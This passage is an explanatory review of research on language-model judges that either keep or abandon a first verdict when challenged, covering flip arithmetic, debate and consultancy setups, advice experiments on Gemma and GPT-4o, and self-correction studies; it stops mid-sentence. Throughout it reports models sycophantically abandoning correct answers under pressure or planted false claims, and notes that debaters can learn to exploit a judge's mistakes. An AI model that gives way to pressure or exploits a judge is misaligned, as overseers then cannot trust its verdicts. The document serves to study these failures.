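# When language-model judges cling to a first verdict and when they abandon it

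## Two ways a judge can go wrong after its first verdict

A model judge is a large language model that decides whether an answer is correct, whether a chatbot's reply is safe, or which of two texts is better. Companies use such judges to score benchmarks, moderate content and stand in for human raters when training other models. Before deployment, a developer normally compares the judge's verdicts with labels that experts have checked, and accepts the judge if the two agree often enough. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, points out that a judge can pass this check by being right on average and still change its verdict as soon as somebody objects.

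A judge that hears an objection can fail in two opposite ways. Entrenchment is keeping its prior verdict, the answer it held before the objection, when the new evidence should have changed it. Capitulation is abandoning the prior verdict when the new evidence gives it no good reason to, which is harmful when that verdict was correct.

### Where judges hear arguments

This matters most in AI debate, an oversight method that *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed for tasks too complicated for a person to check directly. Two models take turns arguing for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, either a human or another model, decides which of them gave the more true and useful information. The judge's decision also trains the debaters. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes debate as rewarding the system whose answer the judge approves.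 The debaters can therefore learn to exploit any regular mistake the judge makes.

Researchers test whether the second debater adds anything by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues to the judge for one assigned answer, right or wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) traces this baseline to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In the 2026 version, the judge questions the consultant over several turns, and the experimenters run every question twice, once with the consultant on each side.

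Multi-agent debate is a different procedure, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually with no separate judge. Each model in effect judges its own first answer against the others.

In multi-agent debate, the prior verdict is built into the procedure. The judge of an AI debate can also have one because of what it knows, or thinks it knows. Carro and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed. Asked whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing supersonic market or funded exploratory research, that person will lean towards exploratory research before the debate starts. If the experimenter does not measure that leaning, a correct decision after the debate proves little, since the judge may already have known the answer. Prior verdicts also arise wherever a decision can be appealed.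 *Jagged Judges* gives the hypothetical example of an automated moderation system in which a user, or a model acting for the user, contests a ruling and the same judge reconsiders it.

### Four outcomes

In any setting, a judge under challenge can keep a right verdict, keep a wrong one, change a wrong verdict to a right one, or change a right verdict to a wrong one. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets out the same four outcomes for models that review their own answers. A change of verdict is called a flip, which is corrective if it goes from wrong to right and corrupting if it goes from right to wrong.

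Let *a* be the share of first verdicts that are right, *c* the share of right verdicts the judge then drops, and *r* the share of wrong verdicts it then corrects. The last column of the table is for 100 verdicts with *a* = 0.80, *c* = 0.15 and *r* = 0.40.

| First verdict | What the judge does | Share of all cases | Out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Keeps it | a(1 − c) | 68 |
| Right | Drops it (corrupting flip) | ac | 12 |
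| Wrong | Keeps it | (1 − a)(1 − r) | 12 |
| Wrong | Corrects it (corrective flip) | (1 − a)r | 8 |

The judge finishes with a right answer in the first and last rows, so

final accuracy = a(1 − c) + (1 − a)r.

In the example, accuracy after the challenge is 0.68 + 0.08 = 0.76, down four points from 0.80, even though the judge changed a much larger share of its wrong verdicts (40%) than of its right ones (15%). Of the 24 points of error after the challenge, 12 come from right verdicts it changed and 12 from wrong verdicts it kept.

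Subtracting *a* from the formula gives the change in accuracy, (1 − a)r − ac, which is positive only if

r/c > a/(1 − a).

A judge that is right 80% of the time has four right verdicts for every wrong one, so to avoid losing accuracy it must correct wrong verdicts at no less than four times the rate at which it corrupts right ones. The example judge's correction rate is only 2.7 times its corruption rate, so it loses accuracy. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates that the required ratio rises from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. At 95%, a judge that abandons more than one in nineteen of its right verdicts loses accuracy even if it corrects every mistake. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) states the same condition for small open models, calling the two rates "repair" and "damage".

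Real models fall short of this threshold. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to reconsider its answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it corrected 49.6% of its wrong answers and dropped 11.6% of its right ones. Accuracy still fell from 84.3% to 82.3%, because a model that starts at 84.3% must correct wrong answers at about 5.4 times the rate it drops right ones to break even, and this one did so at 4.3 times the rate. *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials-science problems, shows the effect of starting accuracy within one experiment. When five models reviewed their own answers, accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions, where they had the most right answers to lose, by 1.8% on medium ones and by 1.1% on hard ones.

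The two rates depend on the task and the source of the argument as well as the judge, though. Reitich gave Llama 3.2, a small open model, worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems from Mistral, another open model. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and changed only 10 of its 173 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

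*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends this calculation to many rounds of revision, assuming that a question's two rates stay the same from round to round. Accuracy then settles at r/(r + c), wherever it began. With the example's rates, that level is about 73%, so repeated challenges lower the accuracy of a judge that starts at 80% (to 76% after one round and 74% after two) and raise the accuracy of a judge that starts at 60%.

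A before-and-after accuracy score shows none of this. Reitich takes a published result in which GPT-4 went from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. The model could have corrupted eight correct answers and fixed none of its nine mistakes, or corrupted seventeen and fixed all nine. Telling these cases apart requires a record of each item before and after the review.

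### Why most flips can be corrupting without any bias towards falsehood

The results of these experiments are commonly reported as the share of all flips that were corrupting. That share is easy to misread because it depends on the judge's initial accuracy. Suppose that a judge on a yes-or-no question is equally likely to flip whether its first verdict was right or wrong, so that *c* and *r* are equal. Corrupting flips then make up *ac* of all cases and corrective flips (1 − *a*)*c*, so the corrupting share of flips is *a*. If a judge is 80% accurate and reverses its verdicts on a coin toss, 80% of its flips will be corrupting, even though it is no more likely to abandon a right verdict than a wrong one.

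In the worked example 12 of the 20 flips, or 60%, are corrupting, from a judge whose flips clearly favour the truth. (With more than two possible answers the distortion gets worse, since a random move away from a wrong answer usually lands on another wrong one.)

*Jagged Judges* found that 56–63% of flips were corrupting (from right to wrong) under scripted challenges, and 70% were when another model adapted its arguments to the conversation. Since these shares are above half, the pressure lowered accuracy. The study also concludes that the judges' sycophantic tendencies overpower accurate reassessment, but the corrupting share alone can't establish this because it also depends on how accurate the first verdicts were. If 75% of them were right, a corrupting share of 60% means that the judges dropped right verdicts at half the rate at which they corrected wrong ones. If only 50% were right,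 the same share means that they dropped right verdicts at 1.5 times the rate at which they corrected wrong ones. The researchers deliberately picked borderline items, so we can't safely assume a high starting accuracy. In an invented example in the study's appendix, a judge is right on three items out of five and flips on all five. Its corrupting share is 60% simply because 60% of its first verdicts were right.

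### What it means for one failure to dominate

The question of which failure is the bigger problem has at least three answers for the same judge, depending on what one counts.

One can compare two conditional rates, the share of wrong first verdicts that the judge keeps and the share of right ones that it drops. In the worked example, the judge keeps 60% of its wrong verdicts and drops 15% of its right ones, so the rate of entrenchment is four times as high. This is the natural comparison for describing whether a judge tends to cling to its verdicts or abandon them.

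One can instead compare shares of the final errors, with *ac* for right verdicts the judge dropped and (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) for wrong ones it kept. In the example, each accounts for 12 points of error, but that tie depends entirely on the starting accuracy. If *a* rises to 0.95 and both rates stay the same, dropped right verdicts cause about 14 points of error and kept wrong ones cause 3. If *a* falls to 0.60, the figures are 9 and 24. So as judges' first verdicts become more accurate, capitulation will account for a larger share of their mistakes even if their behaviour under challenge does not change.

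*BASIL* (2025) instead measures sycophancy by how far the judge's confidence ends up from that of an ideal Bayesian observer given the same evidence. A judge that should fall from 90% confidence to 55% but only falls to 85% has under-reacted by 30 points, though it was right to keep its verdict. Flip counts miss this kind of error. Giving in to social pressure can also offset under-reaction. In *BASIL*, pressure increased the error of models that were already over-reacting to the evidence, but it brought under-reacting models closer to the rational answer in all but one comparison. The study treats this as an accident rather than an improvement in reasoning, which seems right because the pressure would have pushed just as hard in the wrong direction.

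### When keeping a wrong verdict is not a mistake

The definitions of both failures depend on whether the judge should have changed its verdict, which is harder to decide than whether the verdict was right. A judge is entrenched only if it keeps its verdict after a challenge containing an argument or fact that should have changed a sensible reader's mind. Suppose a judge wrongly labels a message safe, is asked only "Are you sure?", and keeps its verdict. It is still wrong, but it isn't entrenched, because the question contained no information about the message that would justify a change.

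Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, whether the change is toward the truth or away from it. They do so because good evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer and a baseless assertion is sometimes true. By this standard, a judge that drops a right verdict because of strong but misleading evidence has not capitulated, but one that adopts the truth because somebody insisted on it has. Most experiments record only the outcomes, so their *c* is best read as an upper limit on harmful capitulation, and their 1 − *r* as an upper limit on how many wrong verdicts survived through entrenchment.

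Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person or agent it is talking to at the expense of accuracy, is one cause of capitulation. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) applies the word only when the user signals a belief or preference, the model moves towards it, and the model gives up its independent judgment in doing so. If the model keeps its independent judgment, the move may be an ordinary response to evidence. Models can also capitulate to sources other than the user. Shapira and colleagues attached false claims to factual questions and found that four models released in 2026 followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user.

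They also found that models that are easier to mislead tend to be easier to correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's contrary suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the rates were 27% and 98%. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct. A test of sycophancy alone would rank Opus 5 far ahead because it would not count the correct suggestions Opus 5 rejected.

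Finally, some flips have nothing to do with the challenge, because language models vary from run to run and a judge may reverse itself when simply asked again. *Jagged Judges* measured this by repeating the identical query, adding a random string to the instructions, and swapping the order of two arguments. Across the three tests, the nine judges changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on 7% of items after a first challenge, barely more than it did with no challenge, while GPT-5 flipped on 32%, several times its unchallenged rate. Without that baseline, Gemini's 7% would look like mild capitulation. If random flips are equally likely for right and wrong verdicts, an accurate judge's random flips will mostly turn right verdicts into wrong ones, for the reason given above.

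### A test that needs no answer key

Many questions have no known right answer, so we can't sort a judge's flips on them into corrective and corrupting ones. One way around this is to use the martingale property, the rule that a rational judge's expected later belief equals its present belief. If you can predict that tomorrow's debate will leave you more confident, you already have grounds to be more confident today.

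Suppose a judge is 70% sure that the first debater is right, and the next argument will change this to either 90% or 40%. The rule requires a 60% chance of the rise and a 40% chance of the fall, since 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 40 = 70. The belief may move far in either direction, but its average change is zero. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, write this as E[Δb | b = p] = 0 for every starting value p, where b is the belief before the argument and Δb is the change in it. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same requirement to a model that answers one question repeatedly. The model's belief should not shift systematically as its own answers accumulate.

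He and colleagues measure departures from the rule by plotting the change in belief against the starting belief over many questions and fitting a straight line. The rule predicts a slope of zero. A positive slope means that judges tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, whether for or against a claim, which He and colleagues define as entrenchment. A negative slope means that judges tend to move back from their initial leaning, as a judge would if it gave way to whoever objected. A single case can't show either pattern, because a judge that grows surer may have heard good evidence for what it already believed.

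The rule holds for the judge's own probabilities, which limits what we can conclude from the slope. A judge that says 90% but is right only 70% of the time should lose confidence on average when it gets good evidence. Its slope would then be negative, and it would seem to abandon its verdicts too easily when it was actually correcting its overconfidence.

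## The advice experiment: one model shows both failures

We can only tell whether a judge changed its confidence too much or too little after a challenge if we know how strong the challenge was, and the strength of most arguments is hard to measure. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by challenging the judge with another model's answer and a stated probability that the answer is right. Bayes' rule then determines how much the judge's confidence should change. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and University College London, found that the same model could change its confidence too little or too much on the same questions, depending largely on whether it could see its own first answer. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in 2026 as *Competing Biases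 underlie Overconfidence and Underconfidence in LLMs*. The figures that follow come from the 2025 preprint.

### A question, then advice

The main subject was Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. In the first turn, it chose between two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers set the wrong option 50% above or below the true latitude, aiming for the model to answer correctly about three-quarters of the time.

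In the second turn, the prompt repeated the question and described another language model that knew the same dataset and had a certain accuracy. The researchers varied three things:

- The transcript either showed the model's own first answer or had "xx" in its place.
- The adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or had "xx" in place of an answer.
- The adviser's stated accuracy ran from 50%, which the prompt described as random chance, to 100% in steps of ten.

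That makes 36 conditions, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of them.

The adviser was fictional, and in the opposing condition it contradicted every first answer, right or wrong. Gemma is right about 76% of the time on this task, so the opposing advice was correct in only about 24% of cases, whatever accuracy the prompt claimed. Kumaran and colleagues therefore compare the model's reaction with the information in its prompt rather than with the true latitudes. This is the right way to judge whether a change was warranted, but it does not give separate rates of corrective and corrupting flips.

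Researchers could not run the hidden condition on people, because people remember what they have just said. A language model's only record of its earlier reply is the transcript, so the researchers could note Gemma's first answer and its confidence, then delete the answer. With the answer deleted, nothing in the transcript showed whether the adviser agreed with it. "Opposing advice" in the hidden condition therefore means only that the adviser named the option Gemma had not picked.

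### Reading confidence from the model's scores

The researchers did not ask Gemma how sure it was. Before a language model writes its next word or letter, it computes a score, called a logit, for every candidate. Kumaran and colleagues read the logits for "a" and "b" at the point where the model was about to give its answer, and converted them into probabilities:

confidence in a = exp(x_a/τ) / [exp(x_a/τ) + exp(x_b/τ)].

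Here x_a and x_b are the two logits, and τ is the temperature, which makes the probabilities less extreme as it rises. With τ = 1, a logit 6.6 higher than its rival gives a confidence of 99.9%. Gemma was not right nearly that often, so the researchers used 40,000 separate questions to find the temperature at which confidence best matched accuracy. At that temperature, 3.3, the same gap gives a confidence of 88%. Confidence and accuracy still differed by about nine percentage points on average after this adjustment.

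They then tracked Gemma's confidence in its first choice, even when it switched to the other option. A fall from 80% to 30% means the model now gives the other option 70%.

### What an ideal observer would do

Let *p* be the judge's confidence in its first answer and *q* the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser disagrees on a question with two options, exactly one of them is right. The chance that the judge is right and the adviser wrong is p(1 − q), and the chance of the reverse is (1 − p)q. An ideal Bayesian observer's confidence in its first answer should therefore become

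p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q].

Suppose a judge is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The product is 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24 for the judge being right and 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14 for the adviser being right, so the judge's confidence should fall to 0.24/0.38, or about 63%. The judge should be noticeably less sure but still keep its answer. If the same adviser had agreed, the judge's confidence should have risen to 0.56/0.62, or about 90%.

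The formula implies that the judge should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence, and that advice from an adviser who is right half the time should have no effect. Both rules assume that the two models make mistakes independently. The prompt described the adviser as trained on the same data, so the models might share mistakes, but that would only strengthen the case for ignoring disagreement from the less accurate model.

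### Clinging to a visible answer

Averaged over every kind of advice, Gemma changed 32.5% of its first answers when they were hidden from it and 13.1% when they were shown. With its first answer shown, it never switched in the 24,000 trials where the adviser agreed or gave no answer. Under opposing advice, it switched 39.2% of the time when its first answer was shown and 85.0% of the time when it was hidden.

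Keeping an answer when there is no new information is harmless in itself, but Gemma's confidence in the answer also rose, which is a problem because it had received no new information to justify the increase. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that seeing the first answer added 21 percentage points to confidence in it, after accounting for the advice. They call this choice-supportive bias, a term from research on human decisions, because the extra confidence comes only from seeing that one has already given the answer.

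This bias makes a judge harder to correct even before anyone argues with it. Suppose its confidence should be 75% but rises to 90% because it can see its own verdict. Disagreement from an adviser with 80% accuracy would be enough to change its answer at 75%, but at 90% it lowers the judge's confidence only to 69%. The judge would therefore keep a verdict it should have dropped, even if it applied Bayes' rule perfectly to the adviser's disagreement.

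### Giving way to opposing advice

An ideal observer would switch whenever the adviser's accuracy exceeded its confidence in its own answer, and would always switch for an adviser with 100% accuracy, so an 85% switching rate does not prove capitulation. Kumaran and colleagues therefore compared how far Gemma's confidence moved with how far Bayes' rule says it should move. When Gemma could not see its answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have. Supporting advice moved it 1.095 times as far, which is close to correct.

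The researchers ran 10,000 questions per condition with the first answer hidden and plotted how often Gemma switched against its initial confidence. Gemma nearly always switched below a certain confidence and became resistant quite abruptly above it. The table shows the error more concretely by comparing the confidence at which Gemma switched half the time with the point where an ideal observer would stop switching.

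| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal observer's threshold | Gemma 3 12B's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

At higher stated accuracies Gemma switched almost every time, so there was no threshold to find.

The 50% row is the clearest evidence of capitulation in the experiment. The prompt described that adviser as no better than chance, yet Gemma still abandoned most of the answers in which it had 70% confidence. In effect, it treated the adviser as 77% accurate. The 2.58 ratio can't capture this case because the correct update is zero, which makes the ratio undefined.

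### When the two biases nearly cancel

Kumaran and colleagues scored each condition by the model's final confidence in its first answer minus the ideal observer's, averaged over questions. Positive scores mean overconfidence and negative ones underconfidence. They repeated the analysis on the larger Gemma 3 27B and on OpenAI's GPT-4o, for which they made the latitude questions harder so that accuracy stayed near 78%.

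| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | 0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| None | Shown | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
| Agrees | Hidden | 0.051 | 0.027 | −0.015 |
| Agrees | Shown | 0.090 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| Opposes | Hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Opposes | Shown | 0.086 | 0.007 | −0.250 |

The last row matters most for judges, because a judge facing an appeal normally has its earlier verdict in the transcript. Gemma 3 12B was only slightly overconfident there, by 0.086, because seeing its own answer raised its confidence while the opposing advice lowered it too much. Gemma 3 27B was off by less than one point. Hiding the first verdict, an obvious remedy for entrenchment, would have made both models much worse in this condition.

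Neither Gemma model updated well. The two errors happened to be similar in size and cancelled out, so a change in either would reveal the other. The score is also a signed average, so cases where the model was overconfident can offset cases where it was underconfident.

GPT-4o shows that the cancellation is unreliable. Seeing its answer raised its confidence by a similar amount when there was no advice, but barely reduced how often it switched when the adviser disagreed, from 87.9% to 83.8%. OpenAI's o1-preview behaved more like the Gemma models, switching 36.2% of the time with its answer in view and 81.8% without, though nobody could measure its confidence because OpenAI does not release its logits. A small DeepSeek chat model could not use the advice at all, switching more often when the adviser agreed with it (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%).

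When given the same opposing advice with their first answers in view, Gemma 3 12B leaned slightly towards entrenchment and GPT-4o leaned strongly towards capitulation. Which failure appears depends on the sizes of the two biases, which vary from model to model.

The preprint also reports that Gemma 3 12B overweighted opposing advice by a factor of 2.0 when it could see its answer, although its confidence fell slightly too little on average, as the table shows. The factor estimates the effect of the advice alone, because the researchers first subtracted the average confidence boost that Gemma got from seeing its answer without any advice. Suppose confidence should fall by 17 points but falls by only 13, leaving the model 4 points overconfident. If seeing its answer added 21 points, the advice alone must have taken away 34, twice the correct amount.

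That estimate also assumes the boost is the same size with and without opposing advice, and the table suggests it isn't. Showing Gemma 3 12B its answer raised its score by 0.21 when there was no advice and by 0.39 when the advice opposed the answer. This may be partly because confidence already near 80% has little room to rise until something lowers it.

### Why does a visible answer have this effect?

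Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations for the choice-supportive bias.

Gemma might have been copying the answer in the transcript without looking at the question again. To check, they used a task that Gemma always got right, picking the even number out of two, and planted the wrong answer as its earlier reply. Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the transcript showed its real answer, so it must have been reprocessing the question. It kept the planted error about a quarter of the time, even on this easy task, but in some of those trials the adviser backed the error.

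Another possible explanation was that the model gives more weight to anything written in the prompt than to what it has to recall from training. To test this, the researchers made up 400 cities, gave each a four-letter name and a latitude, and put the whole list in the prompt, so that it contained both the facts and the first answer. Gemma still switched less when it could see its first answer (17.2% against 33.2%), and most of the original effect remained. According to the preprint's main text, the bias did not differ significantly in size from the original one, but according to a caption it was significantly smaller.

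The last control changed only the source of the visible first answer, which the prompt attributed to another language model of similar size and unknown accuracy. The bias disappeared. Gemma switched 33.2% of the time when that answer was shown and 31.3% when it was not.

A rational judge would do nearly the opposite. Another model's answer is some evidence, even if its accuracy is unknown. Gemma's own answer was a single letter drawn from the same knowledge it would use to answer again, so seeing that letter should have added no information. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency. They compare it with experiments in which people judge the direction of moving dots, then estimate the exact direction in a way that favours their first judgment.

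### Sycophancy and confirmation bias

The researchers attribute the results to choice-supportive bias and a general oversensitivity to contradiction, and argue that neither of two more familiar biases explains them.

Confirmation bias, as they use the term, means giving extra weight to evidence that supports one's choice. If Gemma had this bias, it would have overreacted to agreement, but it hardly did when its answer was hidden. When its answer was visible, its confidence after agreement was mostly above 90%, which left too little room to detect an overreaction. They leave open whether confirmation bias appears in other settings.

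Sycophancy, as Kumaran and colleagues define it, would make a model overweight another party's opinion whether that opinion agreed or disagreed with its own. Gemma overweighted only disagreement. It also resisted advice more when it was more confident, and it became more confident when it could see its own answer, which deference to others can't explain. The researchers reject sycophancy only as the full explanation. They suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too deferential to opposing views, which would make sycophancy part of the reason they give in.

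The difference between agreement and disagreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because confidence of 80% can fall by 80 points but rise by only 20. At that confidence, the model can overreact by a factor of up to 4.8 when an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, but by at most 1.9 when the same adviser agrees. At 90% accuracy, the limits are 1.6 and 1.2. A model that overrated all advice equally would therefore show most of its error when the advice opposed it.

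A model can also produce this pattern by giving its own first view too little weight. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) measured how much of its initial leaning a model keeps when outside evidence arrives. They express this as an exponent on the model's initial odds, where 1 is the rational value. On arithmetic problems, all nine models fell between 0.20 and 0.65.

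For example, a model that is 80% confident has odds of 4 to 1. If it gives its initial view a weight of 0.4, those odds shrink to 4^0.4, or about 1.7 to 1. When an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the model's confidence then falls to 43% instead of 63%, so it switches when it shouldn't. When the adviser agrees, its confidence stays at 80% instead of rising to 90%. If the model also overrates the adviser, treating it as about 84% accurate, disagreement lowers its confidence to 24%, while agreement raises it to 90%, the correct level. The model would seem to weigh agreement correctly because the two errors cancel, but both errors lower its confidence when the adviser disagrees.

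Nobody has fitted this account to Gemma's latitude answers, so it remains a possibility. Underrating its own view can't fully explain how Gemma responded to the adviser with 50% accuracy. Shrinking a 70% confidence towards 50% would still leave the first answer more likely to be right, yet Gemma usually dropped it, so it must have given some weight to uninformative advice.

### How far the results carry over to judges

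The latitude task is very different from judging a debate. The questions are short, the judge picks one of two options without writing out any reasoning, and the adviser gives no reasons. Kumaran and colleagues also found both biases on four-option questions from SimpleQA, a hard set of factual questions on which Gemma 3 12B was right 40.5% of the time. A statistical model they fitted to those answers closely predicted Gemma's confidence and switching on a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The biases are therefore not limited to latitude questions, though the advice still came without an argument.

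The models are also old. Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview all came out at least eighteen months ago, and nobody appears to have rerun the full two-turn design on a model released in 2026, though several newer experiments test parts of the design.

Later work supports the finding that models are more confident in an answer when they see it as their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, presented the same answer to a multiple-choice question either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Across six open models, average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher for the model's "own" answer, depending on the measure. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 8 to 22 points. The researchers tried all four options for each question, so placing an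 answer in the model's turn raised confidence even though the model would not have chosen most of these answers itself. The models received no advice, so the experiment can't show whether the extra confidence makes them harder to correct.

*Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) tested that on Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from February 2026. The model first answered difficult multiple-choice questions with a few sentences of reasoning. A later prompt told it that another participant had chosen a different option, with or without a persuasive argument. The prompt either included the model's earlier reasoning and answer or left them out. The table covers questions that the model got right only some of the time.

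| Advice from the other participant | Earlier answer left out | Earlier answer included |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claim alone: right answers lost | 27.6% | 1.9% |
| Wrong claim with a false argument: right answers lost | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| Correct claim alone: wrong answers fixed | 80.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct claim with a true argument: wrong answers fixed | 95.0% | 71.4% |

As with Gemma, seeing the earlier answer made the model more likely to keep it, whether it was right or wrong. Some of this effect doesn't depend on advice, since the model also changed fewer wrong answers on its own when it could see its earlier work (8.5%, against 21.4% when it couldn't). After adjusting for that, Ni found that corrections from a bare claim still dropped by 40 points, while the drop for a true argument was no longer statistically reliable. Resisting a bare claim is partly reasonable, because an unsupported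 claim from an unknown participant is weak evidence. But the results suggest that experiments with bare advice overstate how firmly a judge will hold a visible verdict once somebody gives it reasons to change.

Ni's results conflict with those of Kumaran and colleagues on whether a model protects an answer only when it is the model's own. When Ni presented the same reasoning and answer as another participant's work, the models protected right answers just as well. The results may differ because Gemma saw only a single letter, which gave it no reason to keep the answer unless it treated the letter as its own commitment, whereas Qwen saw a worked solution that could persuade it whoever had written it. Ni also tested a bare answer attributed to someone else, the closest match to the Gemma control, but about a fifth of the replies in those conditions hit the length limit and the result was inconclusive.

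There is also newer evidence that models overreact to outside information. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tracked the beliefs of reasoning models as they searched for the best candidate in a series of experiments. Compared with a Bayesian benchmark, the models overreacted to new data and did not cling to their initial beliefs. Kawada and Kellis found that being able to spot an error doesn't keep models from accepting it. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it later adopted it in 93–100% of cases when it was presented as outside evidence.

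Current models still differ widely in how readily they give way. Ni cites a September 2026 experiment by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers and fewer than 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

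## Rethinking alone: self-correction without outside argument

In the advice experiment, the model received a second opinion. Many systems instead tell the model to check its own answer. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no new information, meaning no answer key, search results or argument from anyone else.

If a model abandons a correct verdict after rethinking it without outside argument, it has capitulated. Keeping a wrong verdict counts as entrenchment only if the model's own review found a reason to change it, and most experiments don't record whether that happened.

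### Three experiments from 2023

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used three prompts to have a model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and then answer again. Accuracy fell in nearly every test.

| Model | Task | First answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | School maths (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
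| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Common-sense multiple choice | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | School maths | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | Common-sense multiple choice | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | School maths | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | Common-sense multiple choice | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

On the common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell 37.7 points in the first round, so it must have abandoned at least 49% of its right answers. On the maths problems, it changed only about a quarter of its answers over two rounds and its accuracy fell 1.2 points, so it can't have abandoned more than about 17% of its right answers.

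Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that some of them had used the answer key to stop the process once an answer was right, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. With the answer key used this way, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 195, and Reitich points out that it must have fixed exactly four of its nine mistakes. Without the answer key, it fell to 183 after one review. If it again fixed no more than four mistakes, it must have changed between eight and twelve right answers (4–6%) to wrong ones. GPT-4 therefore kept most of its wrong answers and nearly all of its right ones, and still lost accuracy.

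Another reported gain from self-correction was on a writing task in which the review prompt gave fuller instructions than the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the first prompt, the initial score rose from 53% to 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1%.

The FlipFlop experiment replaced the review with a short challenge from a simulated user. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) gave ten models seven classification tasks and followed each answer with one of five challenges. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17 points. These figures overstate the effect of simply asking a model to reconsider, because three of the five challenges also said or implied that the answer was wrong. After a plain "Are you sure?", models changed 24.8% of right answers and 36.4% of wrong ones, and accuracy fell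 by 8.1 points.

All ten models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so their changes contained some information about which answers were wrong. Across the five challenges, GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, a ratio of 2.9. Because it started at 88.4% accuracy, it needed a much higher ratio, 7.6, to break even.

Some judges tended to flip toward one label. When GPT-4 judged whether summaries were consistent with their sources, about 95% of its flips went from "inconsistent" to "consistent". Almost all of the flips by Cohere's Command-XL went from "consistent" to "inconsistent". Letting users challenge these judges would have made GPT-4 more lenient and Command-XL stricter, whatever the quality of the summaries.

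*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) reported the opposite failure, in which models reflecting alone rarely disagreed with themselves. The researchers made models reflect on an answer for five rounds and marked by hand whether each round disagreed with the one before. They named this failure "Degeneration-of-Thought", meaning that a model cannot produce new ideas once it has become confident in an answer.

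In one of the study's examples, the model had to work out how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The intuitive answer is three, but the right answer is four. When asked to reflect, the model wrote that it had used the correct formula and stayed with three. On 200 questions with similar traps, reflection raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 26.0% to 27.5%, a net gain of three questions. The study did not report how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

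The choice of questions explains part of the contrast with FlipFlop. GPT-3.5's first answer was wrong on about three-quarters of the trap questions, so repeating it would usually have meant repeating a mistake. On the common-sense questions in Huang and colleagues' experiment, 75.8% of its first answers were correct, and repeating them would have kept its accuracy at that level.

### Growing surer without new evidence

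Counting flips misses a judge whose confidence in its verdict rises from 60% to 90% as it reasons. The slope test described earlier, which He and colleagues call the Martingale Score, measures this kind of movement.

Let *b* be a judge's initial probability that a claim is true, and Δb the change after it has reasoned. Over many questions, the method fits the line

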